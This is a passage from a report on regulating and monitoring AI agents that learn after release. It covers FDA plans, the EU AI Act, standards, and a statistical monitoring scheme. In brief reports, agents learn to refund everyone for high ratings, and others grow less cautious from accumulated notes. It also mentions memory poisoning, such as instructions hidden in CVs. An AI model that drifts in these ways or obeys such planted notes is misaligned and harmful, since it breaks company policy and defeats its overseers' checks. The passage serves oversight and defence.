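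Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One plausible reason is that a plan helps only if the manufacturer can predict its updates. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, and a manufacturer that later wants to change the plan must generally apply again. A company that releases a new version every two years may find an ordinary application easier.

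Outsiders also cannot always see what a plan contains. The researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83% and an impact assessment for 72%. The FDA expects all three parts in every plan, so the missing ones were probably just left out of the public documents. About three-quarters of the plans included a way to tell users about changes. Most of those relied on new labelling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to users directly. A doctor could therefore miss the announcement and use a device without knowing it had changed.

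These counts do not show whether any authorised device learns continuously. Eglovitch does not report how many of the 43 plans let software make changes without human involvement. The law allows for such plans, and the FDA says it will consider them. The agency calls this an evolving area, notes that automatic changes add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them.

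The agency has also begun work on broader rules. IntuitionLabs reports that in January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on the total product lifecycle of AI-enabled devices. A plan already has to include some monitoring: the FDA expects manufacturers to track safety and performance as they make changes, and asks how they will detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients. But it does not intend to re-examine each change made under an authorised plan, and relies on the manufacturer to test honestly and keep records.

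### Could a plan cover a learning agent?

An advance plan suits an agent whose learning is narrow. For example, the developer of the customer-service agent that began to refund everyone could have allowed it only to add notes on how to solve customers' problems, and ruled out any change to who receives a refund. The protocol could have required a fixed set of test conversations after every ten real ones, with a limit on refunds outside company policy. If the agent failed a test, the developer would have restored its memory from the last successful one, and the agent could have kept learning how to solve customers' problems.

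The FDA allows a device to adapt to one hospital or even one patient, but asks the manufacturer to explain which local conditions justify the changes. If 1,000 companies each had a copy of a self-learning agent with its own memory, the developer would have 1,000 versions to test, which would be expensive. Automated tests might make this affordable, but tests that need an expert's judgement would not scale so easily.

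Agents that write their own tools fit the scheme badly, because a developer cannot describe a tool the agent has not yet devised, and "the agent may write any program it finds useful" is not a specific change that anyone could verify in advance. Under the FDA's approach, each such tool could need a new application, which in practice would mean forbidding the agent to write them. The two regulators' approaches would therefore have much the same effect on a general-purpose agent. Its developer could let a few well-understood parts change within tested limits but would have to freeze the rest.

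Neither answer deals fully with other learning systems. If a rival installs a new pricing program, a seller's own program has not changed, so a plan for controlling modifications does not apply. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to name the events that will trigger retraining or a new test. A developer could borrow this idea and include changes in how other companies' programs behave, provided that someone monitors those programs.

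## What the EU AI Act and its standards require after a system is released

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system may keep learning after release if its provider planned and assessed the changes beforehand. This is closer to the FDA's change control plans than to aviation's frozen models, but for most uses nobody outside the company approves the plan. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

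Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and invites the best ones to interview. Each employer's copy has its own memory. Every Sunday, the agent turns the recruiters' decisions from that week into notes and adds them to this memory. In September, the company replaces the backbone model with a newer one from another supplier. Under the Act, the company is the provider and the employers are deployers. The agent is high-risk because Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

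### Managing risks and keeping logs

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate their seriousness in normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and revise its analysis using data from the system in use. One foreseeable risk here is that the notes teach the agent to prefer applicants who resemble earlier hires. Since Zhao and colleagues published their experiments, it has also been much harder for a provider to argue that nobody could foresee harmless notes making an agent less cautious.

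The provider must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 9 sets no schedule for repeating those tests, so whether anyone tests the recruitment agent again in March depends on the provider's own risk analysis and monitoring plan.

Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after release. A useful log for this agent would record each new note, the applications it was based on, and the notes the agent retrieved for each ranking. The Act does not list these items and specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems.

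Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for an agent with a memory. A note the agent saved in January can affect a ranking in September, and by then the employer may have deleted the record of where the note came from.

### Robustness and feedback loops

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle" (quoted in a robustness guideline from the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA, 2025). The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. An accuracy figure measured in January would describe the recruitment agent with an empty memory, and the article does not specify when the provider must measure it again.

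The article has a separate rule for systems that continue to learn. Their providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops.

The recruitment agent could easily develop one. Suppose that applicants from two colleges are equally good, and that the employer hires 30% of those it interviews from each. By chance, the agent's first 100 invitations go to 60 applicants from college A and 40 from college B, so the employer hires 18 and 12. Because most of the hires came from A, the agent moves five more invitations from B to A each week. After eight weeks it no longer invites anyone from B, so it collects no further evidence that might correct the mistake.

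The provider could have the agent record the share of interviewed applicants who were hired instead of the number hired. That share is 30% for both colleges. The provider could also reserve some invitations for applicants chosen at random. Article 15 leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

Providers must also protect their systems against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. The article lists several kinds of attack, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. It does not mention planted memories, such as an instruction that an applicant might hide in a CV so that the agent stores it as a note. The general rule probably covers these too, since the list is not exhaustive.

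### Which changes require a new assessment

The provider carries out a conformity assessment before it sells the agent, and must carry out a new one after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters its intended purpose.

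The European Commission's 2020 White Paper suggested that learning systems might need repeated assessments, but the Act makes an exception for planned learning. Under Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change to a learning system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the provider must also have assessed the change in advance.

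The table applies these rules to the recruitment agent.

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| Weekly notes that stay within limits the provider planned and assessed | No |
| Weekly notes that push the agent past one of those limits | Probably, unless the provider can undo them |
| An unplanned change of backbone model | Very probably |
| A backbone change that the provider planned before the new model existed | Unclear |
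| Use of the agent to choose staff for promotion, which the provider had not planned | Yes, because its intended purpose has changed |

For the weekly notes, the main uncertainty is how specific the plan must be. The exception would cover almost anything if the plan could just say "the agent will learn from recruiters' decisions", but it would be useless if the provider had to list every note in advance. A sensible plan would probably specify what the agent may write notes about and how far its performance may change. For example, the provider could allow notes on unfamiliar CV formats, forbid notes on applicants' backgrounds, and limit the gap between the interview rates of equally qualified men and women to five percentage points.

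Gradual change makes even a precise limit hard to apply. Suppose the provider has assessed gaps of up to five points, and the gap starts at one point and grows by 0.2 points a week. No single update looks serious, but the 21st takes the gap to 5.2 points. The Act does not make clear whether the substantial modification is that update or the whole series. Restoring the previous week's memory should avoid a new assessment, since it brings the gap back within the assessed range, but there is no explicit rule on rollback.

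The backbone change in September is a clearer case. Recital 128 of the AI Act lists a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and a new language model seems at least as significant. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the share of harmful requests that agents carried out varied widely with the backbone. If the provider did not plan the change, it should expect to carry out a new assessment, and should load the accumulated notes from employers' copies before testing the new model.

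Under the definition, a change must affect compliance, while the recital refers to changes that "may affect" it. A provider could still claim that compliance is unaffected if the new model passes every test, but by then it would have done much of the work of a new assessment. It could also argue that it planned the change in January by choosing the tests any new model would have to pass. It is uncertain whether that is enough, because nobody can assess a model that does not yet exist.

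A supplier might also update the model without the provider knowing. Under the amended Article 25, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The European Union added fines for breaching this duty. A careful provider would use the agreement to require notice of any new version.

Responsibility is less clear when users cause the change. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. An employer could conceivably become the provider without changing a setting, if its recruiters' decisions pushed the agent past a limit. It makes more sense to hold the original provider responsible, since it designed how the agent learns, but the Act does not settle this explicitly.

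### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to judge whether the system still complies. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. The article sets no intervals for collecting or analysing the data.

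The Commission was supposed to adopt a binding template for the plan, but the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. A provider releasing an agent in January 2028 would have about four months to use them before release.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the recruitment agent could count. But a bias that grows by 0.2 points a week has no obvious starting date. The provider might become aware of an incident when the gap passes five points, or only when a lawyer concludes the difference is illegal.

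Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate the incident in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not mention changes that the system makes itself. The recruitment agent would update its memory at least twice in 15 days and could overwrite the evidence. The provider should therefore save a copy of the system and suspend learning as soon as it suspects an incident.

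Reports normally go to a national authority. After the Omnibus, they go instead to the Commission's AI Office for many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If the recruitment company had first used its own model and then switched to another company's, the switch could also have changed which authority supervised the agent.

### The timetable and the missing standards

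The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in regulated products. These are the main dates after the Omnibus:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
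| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

The new dates cover only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the classification rules and the duties in Articles 9, 12 and 15. The articles on reassessment, monitoring and incident reports are elsewhere in the Act and kept their original date of August 2026. They have little effect so far because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply.

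The Act will cover systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. According to the European Union, the company may also keep selling copies of the same design. If the recruitment agent had come out in November 2027, new employers could still buy it in 2029, and each copy could keep learning without these duties applying. Adding notes to the memory probably does not change the design, but replacing the backbone probably does. An older recital treats a "significant change" as equivalent to a substantial modification. This does little to clarify the rule, because the definition of substantial modification compares a change with the initial conformity assessment, which such a system may never have had.

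In July 2026 the European Union was still citing late harmonised standards as one reason to postpone the duties. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. In December 2025, AESIA listed the standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still in development. The new dates do not depend on the standards being ready, so providers may have to comply without them.

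### What the draft ISO/IEC standard would have a provider measure

ISO/IEC (2025), in a draft of the international standard 24029-3, sets out statistical methods for testing the robustness of neural networks. It is not a harmonised standard, so following it would not create a presumption that a system complies with the Act. But it is much more specific than Article 15 about what to do at each stage:

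| Stage | Robustness work |
|---|---|
| Inception | List the disturbances that the network should withstand and how to measure their effects |
| Design and development | Describe the data, set any missing thresholds and add newly discovered risks |
| Verification and validation | Test the disturbances separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations |
| Deployment | Check whether new hardware or software has altered the results |
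| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect representative data and apply the original thresholds |
| Continuous validation, for networks that keep learning | Test the updated network on both new and earlier data, and record the results |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests and document how the network and its use have changed |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment to inform the design of a replacement |

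Testing an update on both new and earlier data can reveal a drop in performance that an average would hide, such as the retrained X-ray software's weaker results on older machines. The draft requires the provider to record both results, but its clause on continuous validation does not specify which one the provider should use to decide whether to release the update.

The draft has a bigger gap for the recruitment agent because it defines continuous learning as continuous changes to a network's weights. An agent that learns only through its memory has fixed weights, so it would come under the ordinary monitoring clause, which does not require tests on earlier data after each update.

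In the draft, robustness means maintaining a level of performance, mainly how correctly the system does its task. A provider who measured only correctness could miss a loss of caution like the one in Shao and colleagues' coding agent. To detect such changes, the provider would have to include refusals, or equal treatment of applicants, in the expected performance and set a threshold for them.

The draft also lets providers decide how often to test based on their own risk assessment, and advises only that they test high-risk applications more often. That flexibility is reasonable, because a network that updates every five hours needs a different schedule from one that updates every year. But two providers with similar products could choose very different intervals and both claim to follow the standard.

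### The Spanish guideline on systems that continue to learn

AESIA's guideline is not legally binding either, but its definition of continued learning is broader. It includes systems that developers retrain in planned updates as well as those that learn automatically during use. The recruitment agent's weekly updates would almost certainly count. The guideline describes three ways a system can deteriorate:

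- The model may make systematic errors, for example because it is too simple to capture the patterns in the data.
- The relationship between inputs and correct answers may change. In symbols, P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given an input X, is no longer the same. A CV that once suited a job may no longer do so because the employer now requires a forklift licence.
- The inputs themselves may change, so that P(X) is different. The employer might start to receive many more applications from recent graduates.

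The agent that learned to prefer college A fits none of these groups well. Its fault is closest to a systematic error, because neither the applicants nor the job had changed. But the guideline's remedies for systematic errors, a more complex model or better training data, would not remove the misleading notes.

AESIA also recommends measures of forgetting, which occurs when a system gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. One is backward transfer, usually defined as the average change in performance on earlier tasks after the system has learned later ones. Suppose a system learns to assess applicants for warehouse jobs with 90% accuracy, then for nursing with 88%, and then for driving. If its accuracy is now 84% for warehouse jobs and 86% for nursing, its backward transfer is

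[(84 − 90) + (86 − 88)] / 2 = −4 percentage points.

A provider could calculate this for the recruitment agent after every weekly update, whether the agent learns through its weights or its memory. The techniques the guideline suggests for preventing forgetting apply less widely. One limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, which doesn't help an agent whose weights are fixed.

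Another useful test comes from the guideline's example of software that detects false police reports. The provider randomly changes 5% of the words in a report and checks how much the classification varies. A recruitment company could do the same with CVs. Officers correct the police software's mistakes, and the provider saves the anonymised corrections for a later training run, so the software does not learn continuously.

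The guideline also advises providers to give deployers dashboards and alerts, update the documentation after each retraining, and let the system shut down if it loses robustness and nobody responds. Providers must still choose their own measures and minimum values, which is probably unavoidable in a guideline for all high-risk systems. A company can therefore follow the advice and still set its minimum values too low.

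### Criticisms of the Act

The lifecycle duties cover few of the failures described so far. Chatbots that flatter users, coding agents, customer-service agents and petrol-pricing software are not normally high-risk under the Act. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and the Act generally does not cover testing before a product goes on the market. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. The Act has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice for them contains extensive measures against misuse. These rules could help with a dangerous backbone model, but they are much less suited to a customer-service agent that learns to refund everyone.

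Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of how well an agent performs, though they consider robustness the closest of the three. Article 15 describes robustness mainly as resilience to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The customer-service agent had no fault in this sense, since it correctly learned what earned high ratings. Supporters of the Act can reply that a recital also mentions harmful or undesirable behaviour in unexpected situations, and that Article 15 explicitly deals with feedback loops. This reply is fair for the recruitment agent's bias towards college A, but less convincing for an agent that gradually stops refusing harmful requests, because that can happen without any biased output.

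The Act is also weak on groups of agents. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it is released, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company's role is distinct. Articles 15 and 72 require providers to consider interactions with other systems, but each provider assesses its own product, and no provision clearly requires companies to test their agents together. If applicants use agents that learn which CVs the recruitment agent rates highly, the recruitment agent's provider can monitor the effect but has no right to examine the applicants' agents.

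Many critics object that companies largely assess themselves. The European Union confirms that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. The recruitment company therefore writes the plan for changes and decides whether the plan is specific enough and whether a later change falls within it. The Omnibus created categories for outside assessors qualified in learning systems and in "Agentic AI", but the recruitment company does not have to hire one.

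In the company's defence, an outside assessor could hardly approve every weekly update, and authorities can demand documents and penalise violations. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also inspect premises, require access and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers are useful only if there are enough experts to use them, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily provide them. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is to receive adequate resources, subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

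The delay to the standards is easier to defend. Applying rules in autumn 2026 that providers could not interpret would have cost a lot and might have achieved little. The extra time also gives standard-writers a chance to cover agents that learn through memory. But the delay increases the number of systems that companies can release under the exemption for older designs, and the ISO/IEC draft shows that waiting does not guarantee better coverage of agents.

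Compliance costs weigh most heavily on small companies because many of these costs do not depend on sales. In a hypothetical example, tests for a new assessment that cost €50,000 would take 5% of the revenue of a company with sales of €1 million, but only 0.05% for one with sales of €100 million. If the smaller company changed its backbone four times a year and repeated the tests each time, it would spend a fifth of its revenue on them. The European Union now lets small and medium-sized companies simplify their documentation and parts of their quality management. This reduces paperwork, but the required level of protection stays the same, so the cost of testing may hardly fall.

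High costs could also make products less safe by encouraging a provider to keep an old backbone when a safer one is available. The provider can reduce this risk by including likely replacements in its initial plan and building automated tests that it can rerun cheaply. That investment would be easier to justify if the Commission clarified, before December 2027, how specific a plan for a future backbone has to be.

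## How to monitor and reassess an agent that changes in use

The EU AI Act largely leaves providers to decide what they measure after release and how often. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a NIST report, found broad agreement that companies should monitor AI systems in use, but no settled methods or vocabulary for doing so. Ordinary statistics are still enough to build a workable monitoring plan for a single agent, as long as it does not change too often.

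### NIST's survey of monitoring

The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from companies, universities and federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring and a long list of unsolved problems. Their work is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often monitoring fails. Their literature review also ended in June 2025, before most of the experiments on agents with memories.

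The table applies the six categories to an invented online shop whose customer-service agent answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds.

| Category | Question | What the shop could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the agent still work as intended? | Share of complaints it resolves correctly |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Response times and failed calls to the payment system |
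| Human factors | Do people understand the agent and get good answers? | How often customers ask for a person |
| Security | Can outsiders attack or misuse it? | Attempts to plant false notes in its memory |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and other rules? | Refusals of refunds that the law guarantees |
| Large-scale impacts | How does it affect people more widely? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse than others |

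Several of the unsolved problems are harder for an agent that learns. Participants struggled to detect drift, set a baseline and decide how large a departure from it should lead to action. A self-learning agent is supposed to depart from its baseline, so its developer also has to separate the wanted changes from the unwanted ones. The correct answers needed to check the agent's work are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also did not agree on how often a company should check.

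One participant asked how quick repairs affect the measurement of drift. Suppose the shop's staff delete every bad note they find in the agent's memory, and the rate of unsafe actions stays at 1% for months. The agent may be stable, or it may keep picking up bad notes that the staff then delete. The shop can tell which only if it also counts the repairs.

### The state of American standards for agents

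*AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a programme that NIST launched in February with three aims: voluntary standards led by industry, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' identity and security. NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April. The description does not mention monitoring or learning after release.

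Later publications continued in the same direction. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued in August that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December. This work would help a company identify which agent sent a message, but not whether that agent has become less cautious since last month.

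*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST and two American security agencies, NSA and CISA, is more useful for monitoring. (A recent executive order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Its ten voluntary practices cover how to prepare for, detect, respond to, recover from and report incidents in which agents act outside their instructions. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also suit companies that use such agents.

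The Australian Government has set firmer rules for its own agencies, which must evaluate agents continuously, re-validate them periodically and test how they use memory. The memory tests measure how well an agent updates stored information, how accurately it retrieves that information and how long this takes. An agent that had learned to refund everyone could pass all three tests, because it can store and retrieve a bad lesson as well as a good one.

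### Recording every version

Suppose the shop sells kitchen appliances and bought its agent from a provider. The agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and can pay refunds of up to €200. It asks a courier company's agent about missing parcels. After each conversation, it saves a note to its memory.

The shop counts three things as unsafe actions: a refund outside company policy, the disclosure of another customer's details, and repair advice that could injure someone. In a long trial before release, reviewers found an unsafe action in 1% of conversations.

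The plan begins with a record of exactly which agent handled each conversation. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, working draft) proposes a minimum list for identifying an agent in use: the model and its version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment, the responsible owner and the date. When several agents work together, the record also describes how they communicate and which agents may delegate to which others. The list omits memory, so the shop has to add it, along with the workflow if the software settings do not already specify it.

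The shop can keep a complete record in little space by saving one full copy of the memory each night and recording each change during the day. If the memory is 5 megabytes and each note is about a kilobyte, this takes roughly 6 megabytes a day, or about 2 gigabytes a year. Saving the whole memory after every conversation would take 5 gigabytes a day. An engineer can rebuild any version by taking the previous night's copy and applying the later changes in order, including edits and deletions.

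### Logging inputs and contacts with other agents

For each conversation, the log should contain the customer's request, the notes the agent retrieved, each tool it used and the result, its reply, and the note it saved afterwards. It should also contain every message to or from the courier's agent, with that agent's identity and version if the courier will disclose them.

Logs matter more for these agents than for ordinary software because engineers often cannot reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, said an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so repeating the inputs may not reproduce the incident. They also warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour.

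No single company holds all the records. The shop has the payments and complaints, the provider has the memory, the model's supplier may have its own logs, and the courier has its agent's side of the exchange. If they all attached the same identification number to a conversation, an investigator could match their records. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Some records in the Hugging Face investigation were unreliable, which is a reason to check samples against bank statements and other outside evidence.

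### Repeating a fixed set of tests

Every night, the provider copies the agent and runs 300 test conversations on the copy. Two hundred are ordinary requests, including some of the oldest kinds, to check whether the agent can still handle them. The other hundred try to get it to do something unsafe, for instance by promising five stars for an undeserved refund. The copy uses imitation tools, so it pays no real money, and the provider switches off its ability to save notes so that it doesn't learn from the tests.

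A night's tests would cost about $9 at about 3 cents a task, roughly the rate Ye and colleagues paid in their experiments on task order.

The provider should compare the results with those of the released version as well as the previous night's. Because both versions are run on the same tests, the tests whose outcome changed are the most informative. If the changes were due only to chance, each of these outcomes would be equally likely to have improved or worsened.

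- Suppose failures on the tempting requests rise from 3 to 6, with four new failures and one old failure that the agent now handles safely. Chance would produce a split at least this bad 19% of the time, so the provider has little reason to worry yet.
- Suppose failures rise from 3 to 12, with ten new failures and one recovery. Chance would produce this only 0.6% of the time.

Fixed tests become less useful as developers adjust the agent to pass them. The provider could keep 200 tests unchanged for comparison and replace the other 100 every few months. Even new tests cover only what someone thought to include, so the shop also needs to look at real conversations.

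### How many real conversations to review

Each day, a computer picks 100 of the 1,000 conversations at random for reviewers to read. At five minutes each, this takes a little over eight hours, about one person's working day.

A few unsafe actions in a sample may be bad luck, so the shop has to decide how much evidence it needs. If p₀ is the normal rate of unsafe actions and p₁ is the higher rate that the shop wants to detect, the approximate number of cases required is

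n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constant 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to p₁. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the square roots are 0.0995 and 0.14, so

n = [(0.1637 + 0.1179) / 0.01]² ≈ 790.

The shop would expect about 8 unsafe actions in 790 conversations at the normal rate and about 16 if the rate doubled. It would raise the alarm at 13.

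| Rise in unsafe actions | Cases to review | Days at 100 a day | Reviewers' hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 1% to 2% | 790 | 8 | 66 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 80 | 670 |

These numbers apply only if the shop knows its normal rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 1,800 cases in each sample to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

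Review is a poor defence against rare but serious harm. At a rate of 0.2%, the agent would take about 160 unsafe actions during the 80 days that the shop needs to detect the rise. That may be tolerable for €20 refunds but not for advice that could electrocute someone. The shop should block the most dangerous actions in software where it can, and stop the agent after a single confirmed case.

The shop can reduce the work by reviewing only the conversations where a particular fault can occur. Improper refunds, for example, happen only in conversations that end in a refund. If one conversation in ten ends in a refund, a rise in improper refunds from 0.1% to 0.2% of all conversations is a rise from 1% to 2% of refund conversations. The shop then needs to review 790 refund conversations instead of 8,000 conversations of all kinds. It still needs to review a smaller random sample of the other conversations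 to find faults it did not expect.

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially after weeks of reading harmless conversations. Hsu and colleagues suggest testing whether people who approve an agent's actions are paying attention by occasionally giving them a proposal with a deliberate error and blocking it before it takes effect. The shop could do the same with altered transcripts. If its reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors, a measured rate of 1% probably means a true rate of about 1.25%.

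### An alarm that adds up small signs

Waiting for 790 cases and then starting again wastes information. A cumulative-sum alarm, which factories have used since the 1950s, updates a running score after each day's review:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of unsafe actions that reviewers found on day t. The allowance k lies between the number expected on a normal day and the number expected after the change the shop wants to detect. The shop expects one unsafe action on a normal day and wants to detect a doubling to two, so it sets k to 1.5. The score S rises when xₜ is above k and falls when it is below, but it never goes below zero, so a long good period cannot hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when S reaches a limit h, which the shop sets at 5.

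| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions (x) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Score (S) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

No single day here looks alarming, because even at the normal rate reviewers would find three or more unsafe actions on about one day in 13. But from day 5 until the alarm sounds on day 12, they find 17 in 800 conversations, about twice the normal rate. The score was last zero on day 4, which is a reasonable estimate of when the trouble began.

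With these settings, a false alarm would occur about once every 285 days on average, compared with about every 160 days for separate tests of 790 cases. On average, the alarm would take nine or ten days to detect a real doubling and only about two days to detect a rise to 5%. Lowering the limit h would make the alarm detect problems sooner but also produce more false alarms.

Some alarms work without reviewers. If the agent normally pays about 100 refunds a day, software can count them and suspend payments when the total reaches 130. Ordinary random variation would trigger a suspension on fewer than one day in 500, though a faulty batch of kettles could also trigger one. If the agent began refunding everyone at midnight, it would reach the limit in about three hours, before reviewers started work in the morning.

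### When every conversation produces a new version

All these calculations treat the agent as unchanged between reviewed cases. But this agent saves a note after every conversation, so it goes through about 8,000 versions in the eight days reviewers need to read 790 cases. They see each version at most once. The result is an average over many versions, but the next customer will deal only with the latest.

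The average can hide a sudden change. Suppose the rate of unsafe actions is 1% for seven days and jumps to 9% on the eighth. The average is 2%, just as it would be with a constant rate of 2%, but the agent now acts unsafely more than four times as often as the average. A cumulative sum detects the jump sooner, but it still needs several cases to distinguish a change from chance.

Nightly tests avoid this problem because the provider can ask a single frozen copy any number of questions. But by the following evening the agent has saved another 1,000 notes. At this shop's pace, a collapse within ten conversations, like that of the simulated refund agent, would take about 15 minutes.

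A better solution is to make the agent change less often. It can keep writing notes but store them in a queue it cannot read. The provider adds the queued notes to a copy of the agent, tests the copy, and releases it only if it passes. With nightly releases, reviewers would see 100 cases from each version. If they raised an alarm at three unsafe actions, they would detect a doubling in the rate of unsafe actions only 32% of the time. With weekly releases, they would see 700 cases, enough to detect a doubling about 75% of the time.

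This slows the agent's learning. If the courier changes its returns address on a Monday, the agent may give customers the old one until Sunday. The provider could let the agent use simple facts like addresses as soon as they pass an automatic check, and hold back notes that affect refunds or safety.

Monitoring takes more work when each copy of an agent has its own memory. If 50 shops each have such a copy, a good result in one shop is weak evidence about the others, since even identical runs can diverge. Reviewing 790 cases in every shop would take 39,500 reviews and about 3,300 hours. The provider could run the automatic tests on all 50 copies and send reviewers to those with the worst results. It could also let the shops share one memory that it tests thoroughly, but a bad note would then reach all of them.

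### When to reassess, roll back or retire

A company under pressure to keep its agent running can always find a reason to wait for more data. The shop and the provider should therefore agree in advance what action each alarm will trigger.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The cumulative sum reaches 5, or refunds reach 130 in a day | Stop learning and refunds, restore the last good memory, and investigate |
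| One confirmed case of dangerous advice or disclosed personal data | Switch off that function at once |
| A new backbone model, a new tool, higher refund limits or a new outside agent | Reassess before use |
| 5,000 new notes or 90 days since the last full assessment | Reassess even if nothing seems wrong |
| A third rollback within six months, or the end of support for the model | Retire the agent or redesign how it learns |

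The numbers are only examples, but Hsu and colleagues support these kinds of trigger. They propose that an assessment should carry an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early, such as new uses, more consequential actions, weaker controls and new ways for agents to delegate. They also suggest a stricter option, in which the assessment lapses after a fixed number of days unless somebody renews it. An assessment of a learning agent should probably also expire after a fixed number of notes.

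After the alarm on day 12, the shop would restore the memory from the end of day 4 and lose eight days of notes. This does not recover the money already paid, or stop customers from telling others how they got it. The agent may also learn the same habit again if the update procedure and the customers' ratings stay the same. Engineers therefore have to find and remove the cause, for instance by adding the cost of refunds to the feedback signal. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to verify and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work.

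The right repair depends on who caused the fault. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a control incident as one in which the agent itself departs from its instructions, which excludes actions that an attacker induced. If a fraudster planted a note about refunds, the shop should block his account and remove every note that came from it. If the agent drew the wrong lesson from honest customers, blocking accounts will not help. The agencies also define near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents, such as an improper refund that the payment system blocked. These are worth recording because they may reveal the agent's bad habit before it causes an incident.

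Retiring the agent means switching it off and cancelling its access to payments and customer data. The shop should also test the old agent's memory before giving it to a successor, which would otherwise inherit the habit.

### Who does the checking

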